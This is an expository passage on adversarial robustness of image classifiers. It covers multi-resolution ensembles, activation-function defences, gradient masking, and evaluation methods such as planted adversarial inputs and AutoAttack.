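The highest robust accuracy claimed for a method inspired by eye movements is in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). The eye makes tiny involuntary movements even when it rests on one spot, and how blurred an object appears depends on where it falls on the retina. Fort and Lakshminarayanan suspected that seeing many versions of the same scene helps make human vision robust. Their network receives four versions of each image at once, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels a side, all enlarged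 to the same size. Each version also gets random noise, a small random shift, and slight changes in contrast and colour.

The second part of the method uses the network's intermediate layers. When an attack made the final layer mistake a dog for a car, classifiers trained on the earlier layers mostly still recognised a dog. Fort and Lakshminarayanan therefore combined the predictions of many layers. With a simple average, an attacker could succeed by making a single layer extremely confident, so they used a rule called CrossMax. It subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest score across the layers from all of that class's scores. The final score for a class is the third-highest of its resulting scores, or the median when the predictors are separate networks of equal quality.

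For example, suppose two predictors give "dog" a score of 2 and "car" a score of 0, while a third gives "dog" 0 and "car" 10. The average favours "car", by 3.3 to 1.3. After the first subtraction, the scores for "dog" are 0, 0 and −10, and those for "car" are −2, −2 and 0. The second subtraction changes nothing, because the highest score for each class is already 0. "Dog" is therefore chosen, with a median of 0 against −2 for "car".

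Without adversarial training, the best combination of three such networks had about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 against perturbations of up to 8/255, using the version of AutoAttack meant for randomized defences. The leading adversarially trained networks at the time had 73.71% and 42.67%. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also pointed out that perturbations made against their networks often looked like the target class to a person, which they took as a sign that the networks relied on meaningful features.

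The first attack on the defence appeared later that year, in an early version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024). That version reported robust accuracy close to zero.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that this attack exceeded its own perturbation limit of 8/255. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The total change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and it could reach 160/255 after 20. The attackers had already acknowledged the mistake in December 2024.

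Fort then ran an attack that stayed within the limit against a stronger version of the defence, which used all 54 layers of the network. He measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. He also questioned whether every successful attack should count as a failure of the network. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of possible classes. Most people agreed with the network that a perturbed house was a road and that a perturbed sea was a mountain. If changes of 8/255 can alter what people see in such small images, the usual score is too harsh for some images, though two chosen examples do not show how often this happens.

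The corrected version of the attack paper added results from Zhang and colleagues, who had tested the defence independently. They trained it with its inventors' released code and attacked 100 test images from each dataset with a budget of 8/255. The table shows how accuracy fell as they adapted PGD to the defence, with each row adding to the changes in the row before.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
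|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Made against a copy that averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Combined with the second team's attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The most effective single change was to compute the perturbation with a plain average in place of CrossMax, then apply it to the real defence. CrossMax passes on only one layer's score for each class, and that layer can change at every step, so its gradient is a poor guide for an attack. Zhang and colleagues identified this as gradient masking. EOT handled the random noise and shifts just as it had handled random crops seven years earlier. To avoid repeating an earlier mistake, they saved the finished images and tested them on the original defence with a separate program.

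The corrected figures of about 11% and 14% are for a weaker version of the defence than the one behind the original claim of 72% on CIFAR-10. They come from only 100 images, so they are uncertain by several percentage points. They do not contradict Fort's figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, because he tested a stronger network with a different attack. The defence still seems to give some robustness without adversarial training, but much less than the AutoAttack results indicated.

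## Changing the activation functions

Each unit in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs to get a number z and then applies an activation function. The usual one, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, is

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) turns negative numbers into zero but passes on any change in a positive number in full, however large that number already is. Thousands of tiny changes to the pixels can therefore add up within a unit and again from layer to layer. If this build-up makes perturbations work, a different activation function might stop it. Researchers have tried units that respond only near a particular pattern, units that stop responding to increases above a certain level, and units that compete so that only the strongest produce an output.

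### Units that respond to one pattern

Goodfellow and colleagues tested radial basis function (RBF) units alongside their linear explanation. Each unit stores a centre μ and responds only to inputs close to it. In its simplest form, its output is

exp(−β‖x − μ‖²),

where β sets how quickly the response fades. With β = 1, the output is 1 at the centre, 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.02 at a distance of 2. A linear unit, by contrast, responds more and more strongly as the input moves further in the direction of its weights.

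The table compares three MNIST classifiers on FGSM inputs with ε = 0.25.

| Classifier | Error rate | Average confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no hidden layers | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Deep network | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| RBF, no hidden layers | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The RBF classifier still got more than half of the adversarial images wrong, but it had almost no confidence in those answers, compared with an average confidence of 60.6% on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues called such networks naturally immune in this limited sense. This immunity is useful only if the system can reject low-confidence predictions. The RBF classifier also had low confidence on images of random noise. It never gave any digit a probability above 50%, whereas the deep network did so for 98.35% of the noise images.

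However, an RBF unit recognizes its pattern only in one place and one form, so it generalizes poorly to new images. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to overcome this with deep RBF networks and other models with quadratic units. Every model that suppressed unfamiliar inputs strongly enough to resist perturbations had a high error rate even on its training images. They concluded that making networks easy to train conflicts with making them resistant to attack, and hoped that better training methods would remove the conflict.

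### Saturated networks

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, based their defence on biological neurons. A neuron receives its inputs along branching fibres called dendrites. If dendrites only conducted voltages passively, a neuron could add up its inputs much as an artificial unit does. But dendrites also contain active channels that behave like switches, so only between ten and a few hundred inputs can add up linearly. Many parts of a dendrite are far below or far above the switching threshold, where a small change in the input has no effect.

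Nayebi and Ganguli did not model dendrites directly. They trained ordinary networks with a penalty that pushes units into the flat parts of their activation functions, adapting a method that Goroshin and LeCun had developed for autoencoders. The penalty is

λ Σ φ(z),

summed over every unit in every layer, where φ is small when the unit is in a flat part. For ReLU, which is flat below zero, φ(z) is max(0, z). For the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises from 0 to 1 and is flat at both ends, they used its slope, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)). The slope is 0.25 at z = 0 and 0.00005 at z = 10. Training worked only if λ started at zero and increased gradually.

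They tested the method on MNIST with ε = 0.25. Each table entry gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy on FGSM inputs.

| Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training (FGSM) | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.6% / 0% | 92.27% / 81.71% | 97.01% / 94.43% |
| ReLU | 98.1% / 0.41% | 92.29% / 91.04% | 95.24% / 94.59% |
| Convolutional | 99.35% / 5.62% | 99.32% / 83.83% | 99.33% / 98.45% |

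Saturated networks outperformed adversarially trained ones without training on adversarial inputs. They also withstood most targeted attacks that used 1,000 steps of L-BFGS. In one case, Nayebi and Ganguli ran a gradient attack for 30 million steps without success.

They gave two explanations. As an image changed gradually from one digit to another, the saturated network's output stayed flat for long stretches and then switched abruptly, so an attacker could learn little from the gradients. The weights were also unusually uneven, with a few very large values and many close to zero, as in the brain. This should help even a linear classifier. If a weight vector of length 1 is spread evenly over 10,000 inputs, each weight is 0.01 and their absolute values add up to 100. If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, the sum is 1, and an attacker with the same L-infinity budget can move the score only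 a hundredth as far.

In *Comment on Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) found a simpler reason why the attacks failed. When the input to a sigmoid unit is 40, the true slope is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. But 32-bit arithmetic rounds σ(40) to exactly 1, so the computed slope is 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. In a saturated sigmoid network they trained themselves, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero. For 97.9% of the images, every entry was zero, so FGSM left the image unchanged and the network still gave the right answer. FGSM fooled the network on 62% of the remaining images.

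The attacker can get around this by making the sigmoids less steep while computing the gradient. Dividing a sigmoid's input of 40 by 10 lowers its output only from 1 to 0.98, but raises its slope to 0.018. The attacker then uses the gradient for an ordinary FGSM step and gives the perturbed image to the original network. In the ReLU network, the rounding happened in the softmax, as in defensive distillation, and scaling down the last layer's outputs solved it. The table shows accuracy before and after these corrections.

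| Network | Clean | Ordinary FGSM | FGSM with stable gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary training | 98% | 2.5% | – |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, ordinary training | 98.7% | 0.2% | – |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be sure that the same attack would defeat the original networks. But their networks had similarly uneven weights, so uneven weights alone do not protect a deep network. They also did not repeat the longer attacks, but if a single gradient step fools a network on 98% of images, the network is not robust, even if other attacks fail.

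### Bounded ReLU

A less extreme approach keeps ReLU's linear response to moderate inputs but limits how far it can go. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, used the bounded ReLU,

f_t(z) = min(max(0, z), t),

which stops rising at a cut-off t. If t is too low, the network loses useful information, and if it is too high, the function behaves like an ordinary ReLU.

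Zantedeschi and colleagues supported the use of bounded units with a limit on how much a perturbation can change the network's output. For a ReLU network, the usual limit is the length of the perturbation times the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. With bounded units, every output lies between 0 and t, so two outputs can differ by at most t‖**1**‖, where **1** is a vector of ones with one entry per output. This limit does not depend on the weights, and they argued that it is tighter than the usual one when t is small enough.

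A network with two layers of one unit each shows how the cut-off works. The first unit adds up four equal pixels, and the second doubles the result and subtracts 1, so that

a = f(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) and b = f(2a − 1).

The attacker may change each pixel by 0.1, and t is 1. The table gives a and b before and after the perturbation.

| Each pixel | ReLU: a | ReLU: b | Bounded: a | Bounded: b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
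| 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.8 → 1.2 | 0.6 → 1.4 | 0.8 → 1.0 | 0.6 → 1.0 |
| 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.8 → 0.4 | 0.6 → 0.0 | 0.8 → 0.4 | 0.6 → 0.0 |
| 0.15 → 0.25 | 0.6 → 1.0 | 0.2 → 1.0 | 0.6 → 1.0 | 0.2 → 1.0 |

In the first row, the cut-off halves the change in the output from 0.8 to 0.4. In the other two rows it makes no difference, because neither unit's input rises above t. An attacker can therefore often avoid the cut-off by lowering units' inputs instead of raising them.

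The bound also cannot guarantee that a small perturbation leaves the answer unchanged, because it does not shrink with the perturbation and applies equally to two clean images of different classes. In this example, each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and the perturbation has an L2 length of 0.2, so the new limit of 1 is looser than the ordinary limit of 2 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.8.

Bounded units gave mixed results on their own. On MNIST, with fresh FGSM inputs at ε = 0.1, they raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 73.88% to 87.74% but lowered a residual network's from 61.88% to 58.51%. Zantedeschi and colleagues therefore combined them with Gaussian data augmentation, which adds ten noisy copies of each image to the training set. The next table separates the effects of the two parts of the defence. The sensitivity column gives the average length of the loss gradient on MNIST, and the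 other columns give accuracy on FGSM inputs replayed from a residual network.

| Training | Sensitivity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.061 | 94.46% | 51.55% |
| Noise, ordinary ReLU | 0.024 | 98.47% | 59.96% |
| Noise, bounded ReLU | 0.075 | 98.08% | 55.65% |

The noise seems to have provided all the benefit here. Replacing ReLU with the bounded version lowered both accuracies and made the network more sensitive than the undefended one.

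Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, rebuilt the combined defence from its published description and ran their existing L2 attack on it unmodified, succeeding on every image. The defence increased the average perturbation the attack needed by only about a quarter on MNIST and a fifth on CIFAR-10, and bounded units added practically nothing once the network had trained on noise. Carlini and Wagner found the changes no easier to see than those on an undefended network, although Zantedeschi and colleagues had hoped the defence would force attackers to make visible changes.

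### Steep polynomial units

The next proposal made units respond more steeply instead of limiting them. Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, used the rectified polynomial

F_n(z) = zⁿ if z ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

Their classifier stores 2,000 learned patterns, called memories. It measures how well an image matches each memory, applies F_n to the result, and adds up the memories' support for each digit. The higher the power n, the more the best match dominates. Suppose one memory matches with a strength of 10 and 100 others with a strength of 5 each. With n = 2, the best match contributes 100 and the others together contribute 2,500. With n = 30, the others together contribute less than a ten-millionth of what the best match does, so many weak effects can no longer outweigh one strong match.

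When the power n was 2 or 3, most of the memories learned in training were fragments that several digits share, but when n was 20 or 30, most resembled a whole digit. The error rate on clean MNIST images stayed between 1.4% and 1.8%.

To make adversarial images, Krotov and Hopfield changed each test image step by step towards the model's second choice and stopped one step past the class boundary. The images made with n = 2 or 3 looked like the original digit with a little noise. Those made with n = 30 looked like a blend of two digits and might confuse a person too. They then tested each model on the images made with the other models. The model with n = 30 correctly classified 97% of the images made with n = 2 or 3. Images made with n = 30 often fooled the models with lower powers, but Krotov and Hopfield did not regard this as a failure, since many of those images were ambiguous.

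The 97% is weak evidence of robustness because it comes from a replay test with images that were barely past the class boundary. Every model, including the one with n = 30, misclassified about 99% of its own adversarial images, as the method guarantees. The appearance of those images is better evidence because it suggests that larger and more meaningful changes were needed to make the model with n = 30 misclassify an image. But Krotov and Hopfield showed only a few examples and did not measure the size of the changes.

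The researchers also put steep polynomial activation functions into ordinary deep networks. These networks resisted perturbations better than networks with ReLU but worse than the associative memory, so the researchers concluded that other parts of the model and its training mattered too.

### Units that compete

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, made the competition explicit. Their activation function, k-WTA, looks at all the units in a layer together, keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero:

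φ(z)ⱼ = zⱼ if zⱼ is among the k largest values, and 0 otherwise.

They usually kept 10% or 20% of the units. The function's output jumps whenever a dropped unit overtakes a kept one. With k = 1, the values (5.0, 4.9, 1.0) become (5.0, 0, 0). If a perturbation raises the second value by 0.2, the result is (0, 5.1, 0), so the next layer receives a very different input.

Xiao and colleagues wanted these jumps because they make gradients useless to an attacker, even though they seem likely to make a network less stable. They aimed to make adversarial inputs hard to find, not to remove them. They proved that in a wide enough layer with random initial weights, even a small change in the direction of the input almost always changes which units win. They argued that training still works because different images activate largely separate sets of units. A weight update therefore changes the winners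 for only a few images at a time, and the jumps mostly disappear in the total loss.

The table gives their results for a residual network on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255 and 10% of the units kept. Accuracy under attack is the lowest across five attacks.

| Training | ReLU: clean | ReLU: attacked | k-WTA: clean | k-WTA: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 0.0% | 89.3% | 13.1% |
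| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.5% | 43.6% | 78.9% | 50.7% |
| TRADES | 79.7% | 49.8% | 76.6% | 55.0% |

Attackers had beaten earlier defences of this kind by replacing the non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation. Xiao and colleagues thought this would fail against k-WTA because the approximation errors would build up over many layers. They also found that transferred attacks did no better than direct ones, so one common sign of gradient masking was absent.

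Tramèr and colleagues included k-WTA among the thirteen defences they attacked because its success would have contradicted the view that gradient masking is a fundamental flaw. They defeated it without approximating each layer. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), they ran PGD for 400 steps and estimated the gradient by averaging. The loss may jump up and down over very short distances, but its average over many nearby points changes smoothly and shows which way the loss rises overall. The jumps thus hid the adversarial inputs only from attacks that use the gradient at a single point. The gradients were unreliable even though the usual warning sign was absent.

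### Limits on the logits

Other researchers changed the activation function only near the network's output. Some earlier experiments had linked small logits to robustness, so an obvious idea is to apply a bounded function to the logits just before the softmax. The standard choice is tanh, which replaces the logits z with γ tanh(z), so that each new logit lies between −γ and γ. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020) showed in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* why tanh does not behave as one might expect.

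The proof follows from the gradient of the cross-entropy loss,

∂J/∂zᵢ = γ(pᵢ − yᵢ)(1 − tanh²(zᵢ)),

where pᵢ − yᵢ is again the gap between the predicted probability of a class and its label. At the lowest possible loss this gradient must be zero for every class. The factor pᵢ − yᵢ cannot be zero, because with limited logits no probability can reach 0 or 1. With γ = 1 and ten classes, for example, the correct class can get a probability of at most 0.45. The last factor is zero only when zᵢ is infinite. Training therefore keeps pushing z outwards, and the large numbers that the tanh was supposed to prevent reappear just before it.

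The proof assumes that the network can give any output for any training image. It shows that z grows without limit, but not that the network is vulnerable. The evidence for vulnerability comes from experiments on CIFAR-10, in which networks with small logits but large values of z were easy to fool.

Kanai and colleagues proposed a different function,

g(z) = 2(zσ(z) + σ(z) − zσ(z)²) − 1,

which looks like tanh but reaches a peak of about 1.2 at z ≈ 2.4 and then falls back towards 1. Since the loss is lowest at the peak, training has no reason to push z any further. Beyond the peak, the slope could mislead an attack, so they also made perturbations with tanh in place of g and tested them on the original network. For budgets below 10/255, these were no more effective.

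They also used Square Attack, which searches at random and needs no gradients. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network and training | No limit on logits | With g |
|---|---|---|
| Residual, ordinary | 0.3% | 31.7% |
| Wide residual, ordinary | 0.2% | 30.8% |
| Residual, adversarial | 54.5% | 53.8% |
| Wide residual, adversarial | 59.7% | 60.9% |

The activation function made a large difference only without adversarial training. Gradient masking cannot directly explain an improvement against Square Attack, but that attack is a random search, and 5,000 queries is not a strong test, so the figures of around 31% may still be too high.

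In *Improve Adversarial Robustness via Weight Penalization on Classification Layer*, Xu, Li and Yang (2020) placed a tanh one layer earlier, on the features that the last layer uses, and added a penalty that spreads the classes' weight vectors as far apart as possible. They argued that a ReLU network can lower its loss just by making its features larger, which doesn't help separate the classes, whereas tanh limits the size of the features and forces the network to improve their directions.

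On CIFAR-10 they reported 94.10% clean accuracy and 78.40% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, without adversarial training. That accuracy under attack would have been more than 20 percentage points better than TRADES. However, a tanh unit has almost no slope when its input is large, the same condition that made FGSM fail on saturated networks. A convincing test would need to compute gradients with a less steep tanh, as Brendel and Bethge did with the sigmoid.

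### Smooth units in adversarial training

Adversarial training gives the activation function another role, because the training itself depends on input gradients. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a tiny change in a unit's input can switch its contribution to the gradient on or off. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, compared it with smooth functions such as

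parametric softplus: (1/α) ln(1 + e^(αz))
SiLU: z · σ(z).

With α = 10, parametric softplus looks almost the same as ReLU, but its slope changes gradually. Between inputs of −0.01 and 0.01, the slope of parametric softplus rises from 0.475 to 0.525, whereas ReLU's jumps from 0 to 1.

Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet using one-step attacks from random starting points and tested it with 200 steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255. To find out where smoothness helps, they first kept ReLU in the network and used the slope of parametric softplus only when computing gradients. This let them use the smooth slope in the search for perturbations, the weight updates, or both.

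| Smooth slope used in | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Search for perturbations | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Better gradients in the search for perturbations produced harder training examples but added only 1.5 percentage points of robust accuracy. Better weight updates added 2.8 points and also improved clean accuracy. Using more computation instead was less effective. Doubling the number of attack steps added 0.6 points, while training for twice as long raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

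Replacing ReLU altogether helped more. Parametric softplus raised robust accuracy to 38.7%, and SiLU raised it to 42.3%, with 69.7% clean accuracy. A ReLU network three times as deep reached only 39.4% robust accuracy. The largest network trained with SiLU, EfficientNet-L1, had 82.2% clean accuracy and 58.6% robust accuracy.

Two control experiments suggest that smoothness is responsible. SiLU also responds slightly to negative inputs, so Xie and colleagues designed a smooth function that, like ReLU, is zero for all of them, and it reached 40.3% robust accuracy. They also tested ELU, whose slope is continuous at only one setting. Moving away from that setting lowered robust accuracy by 7.9 points, but by only 0.5 points in a version that is smooth at every setting. SiLU, like ReLU, has no upper limit, so these results don't support the idea that units should stop responding to large inputs.

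The ImageNet result holds up against longer PGD attacks. The SiLU network's accuracy was 48.7% after 5 steps, 42.7% after 50 and 42.3% after 200, so further steps would probably make little difference, although a different kind of attack might still lower it. Xie and colleagues used AutoAttack only on CIFAR-10, where the results for four smooth functions were mixed. Softplus improved robust accuracy by 2.3 points and GELU by 0.7 points, but SiLU and ELU made it significantly worse. The SiLU and ELU networks also had higher training errors, so the problem was in the training and not in the test. Smooth functions are therefore not always better, and the best one on one dataset can be a poor choice on another. On ImageNet, though, the gradient penalty of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also needed smooth functions to work well.

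### Blocking small variations after training

*MeanSparse* (2024) leaves the activation functions in place and adds a step before each one in a network that has already gone through adversarial training. For each channel, which is the output of one filter across the whole image, the method computes the mean μ and standard deviation s over the training set. The added step then replaces values close to the mean with the mean itself:

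output = μ if |z − μ| ≤ αs, and z otherwise.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.20, and α is 0.25. Every value from 0.45 to 0.55 becomes 0.50, and all other values stay the same, so a perturbation that moves a value from 0.48 to 0.53 has no effect. Many of a channel's values lie near its mean, so the step removes a lot of small variations, most of which presumably matter little to the classification. A single α for the whole network controls how much it removes. *MeanSparse* reports better robustness without a loss of clean accuracy.

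The step has a flat region with a jump at each end, the opposite of what helped Xie and colleagues. It is added after training, so it does not interfere with training, but it can interfere with an attack. The slope is zero inside the flat region, so an attacker using gradients cannot tell that a slightly larger change would alter the output. In the example, moving a value from 0.54 to 0.56 changes the output from 0.50 to 0.56, three times the change in the input. An adaptive attack can ignore the step when computing gradients and keep it when testing whether the perturbed image fools the network. Only the improvement that remains under such an attack would be real robustness.

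## Whether a failed attack shows robustness

Nearly every defence described so far came with a report of a failed attack, and in many cases someone later found an attack that worked. Researchers disagree about how much evidence of robustness the earlier failure provided.

### Two views of a failed attack

Researchers who proposed defences usually regarded stopping the known attacks as progress, even if a better attack might exist. A real attacker seldom has everything that a white-box test provides. The operator of an online classifier can keep the parameters secret, limit queries and draw new random numbers for every image. Guo and colleagues thought it particularly important for their image transformations that the attacker could not see those random numbers. A defence that stops the easy attacks also stops anyone without the skill or time to design a better one. *Ensemble Adversarial Training*,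 for example, did very well in a black-box competition, although white-box attacks still beat it. *Beware the Black-Box* examines nine defences to see whether methods that fail against a white-box attacker still help against a weaker one.

Critics replied that a failed attack shows only that this attack failed. Athalye and colleagues noted that a critic needs just one way around a defence, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. They also argued that a defence does not increase robustness if it only makes attacks take more computing time, such as ten seconds instead of one to find an adversarial input. They accepted that some attackers know less than others, but thought that any convincing threat model should at least include an attacker who knows the architecture and training method and can send queries.

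*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. Mathematicians reject a proof that has a hole in it without waiting for a counterexample to the theorem. By the same standard, a defence with a weak evaluation deserves no confidence, even if nobody has broken it yet.

A failed attack is stronger evidence of robustness if the attack was likely to break a weak defence. Suppose that one new defence in ten is robust, and that an attack breaks 40% of the others. If the attack fails, the chance that the defence is robust rises from 10% to only 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 16%. If the attack breaks 95% of weak defences, the chance rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 69%. The proposers were right that a failed attack is some evidence of robustness, but it may be very weak evidence.

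### Three ways to hide a gradient

Gradient masking is a common reason attacks fail against weak defences. A network can learn to mask its gradients, as in one-step adversarial training, or the defence's design can cause the masking. Athalye and colleagues called the second kind "obfuscated gradients" and distinguished three forms.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step that is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the row unchanged, so the slope is zero, but raising it to 0.71 turns another zero into a one. The attacker can substitute a smooth ramp for the encoding when computing the gradient, which Athalye and colleagues named backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).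 The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps. Attacks that also used the substitute in the forward pass worked much less well or not at all. The rounding errors behind defensive distillation and saturated sigmoid networks also produce shattered gradients.

Stochastic gradients come from random choices that the defence makes at test time. Stochastic activation pruning, for instance, switches off randomly chosen units in every layer, so a gradient computed on one run is for a different network from the one used on the next. Expectation over transformation solves this by averaging gradients over several random draws, and ten draws per step were enough against this defence.

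Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long chain of computations, each taking the previous one's output as input. PixelDefend, for example, uses an image-generating model to adjust an image step by step before classifying it. Backpropagation through such a loop multiplies the gradient by one factor per step. A hundred factors of 0.5 give about 10⁻³⁰ and a hundred factors of 2 give about 10³⁰, so the gradient becomes too small or too large for an attack to use. The attacker can replace the loop with an approximation, as in BPDA, or avoid differentiating through it by searching only among inputs that the loop would leave unchanged.

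### The defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues checked how common the problem was among defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They examined all nine papers that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, each under the threat model used in its original paper. The table gives each defence's remaining accuracy under attack. The perturbation budgets differ between rows, so the figures cannot be used to rank the defences.

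| Defence | Form of masking | Dataset | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Image transformations (Guo and colleagues) | Shattered, stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
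| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |
| PGD training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |

One of the six is a doubtful case, because local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how an input lies among its neighbours, was originally proposed as a way to detect adversarial inputs and not as a defence. Defense-GAN, which was only partly broken, replaces each image with the nearest one that a generative model can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial inputs among the images the model can produce, which would defeat a version of the defence that always found the nearest image. The real version finds it only approximately, and this imprecision disrupted the attack.

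Some defences left a network less robust than it would have been without them. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, which a new attack reduced to 30%. PGD training without the encoding kept 47% at the same perturbation budget. The network with the encoding had trained on a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist stronger ones.

### Warning signs

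Athalye and colleagues also listed five results that suggest masking. Each contradicts something that should hold for any network if the attack works properly.

- A one-step attack beats a many-step attack. An attacker who can take many steps has more ways to raise the loss, so a worse result suggests that the search got stuck.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box attack, as happened after one-step adversarial training. The extra knowledge must be misleading the attack.
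- An attack with an unlimited budget fails on some images. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else, so a successful change certainly exists.
- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs where a gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget hardly increases the attack's success, although every perturbation allowed before is still allowed.

The paper on thermometer encoding reported a sign of gradient masking. Its white-box attack reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 80%, but adversarial inputs made against another network reduced it to 67%. This result also weakens the case for masking as a black-box defence. Masking hides the gradient but doesn't remove the adversarial inputs, and an attacker can find them using another network without the hidden gradient.

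The absence of these signs proves much less than their presence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, using a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights and had passed all five checks. They trained networks adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes, with perturbations of up to 4/255. Under PGD with ten steps, the noise raised accuracy from 50.94% to 60.60%. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, lower than without the defence. Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might not cover every case, but other researchers had begun to treat it as a sufficient test.

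### Planting an adversarial input

A more direct way to check an attack is to give it a problem with a known solution. Zimmermann and colleagues do this by changing the defended network just enough to guarantee that an adversarial input exists. For each test image, they proceed as follows:

1. Draw random points well inside the perturbation budget and a few points exactly at its limit.
2. Run all of these through the network, leaving out its last layer.
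3. Train a new last layer that separates the inner points from the points at the limit without error.
4. Run the original attack on the new network, starting from the clean image.

Every point at the perturbation limit is now an adversarial input, so an attack that finds none is too weak. Zimmermann and colleagues required the attack to succeed on at least 95% of images. They also ran a random search with about as many tries as the attack, because the attack's success means little if random guessing does as well.

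The original evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of these eleven defences, and the failures correctly indicated that the other two could be broken too. The original attack on one of these two found the planted input only 4% of the time, and its code let the network's normalization statistics change during the attack. After the code was fixed and more PGD steps were added, the attack passed the test perfectly and cut the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The original attack on the other defence ignored its detector, and a new attack reduced the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

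The test missed two faulty evaluations. In one, the attack worked, but its users had set it to move inputs away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. In the other, the planted inputs were so easy to find that random search found them more than 75% of the time. Passing the test is therefore only a minimum requirement. The test also needs changes for networks without an ordinary last layer. It would have caught the problem with the multi-resolution defence, though, since Zhang and colleagues found that the original evaluation passed for only 60% of inputs.

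### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the guidelines of Carlini and colleagues could evaluate a defence poorly, so they wanted a test that did not depend on the tester's skill. Their test, AutoAttack, counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail.

Two of the four use APGD, a form of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and returns to the best point found so far. One version raises the cross-entropy loss. The other uses the difference of logits ratio,

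DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit),

which is positive only when the network is wrong. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 7 and 5, the value is −3/5 = −0.6. Multiplying all the logits by 100 gives −300/500, which is the same, so a network cannot hide its gradients just by having large logits. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

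The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a class boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search with up to 5,000 queries.

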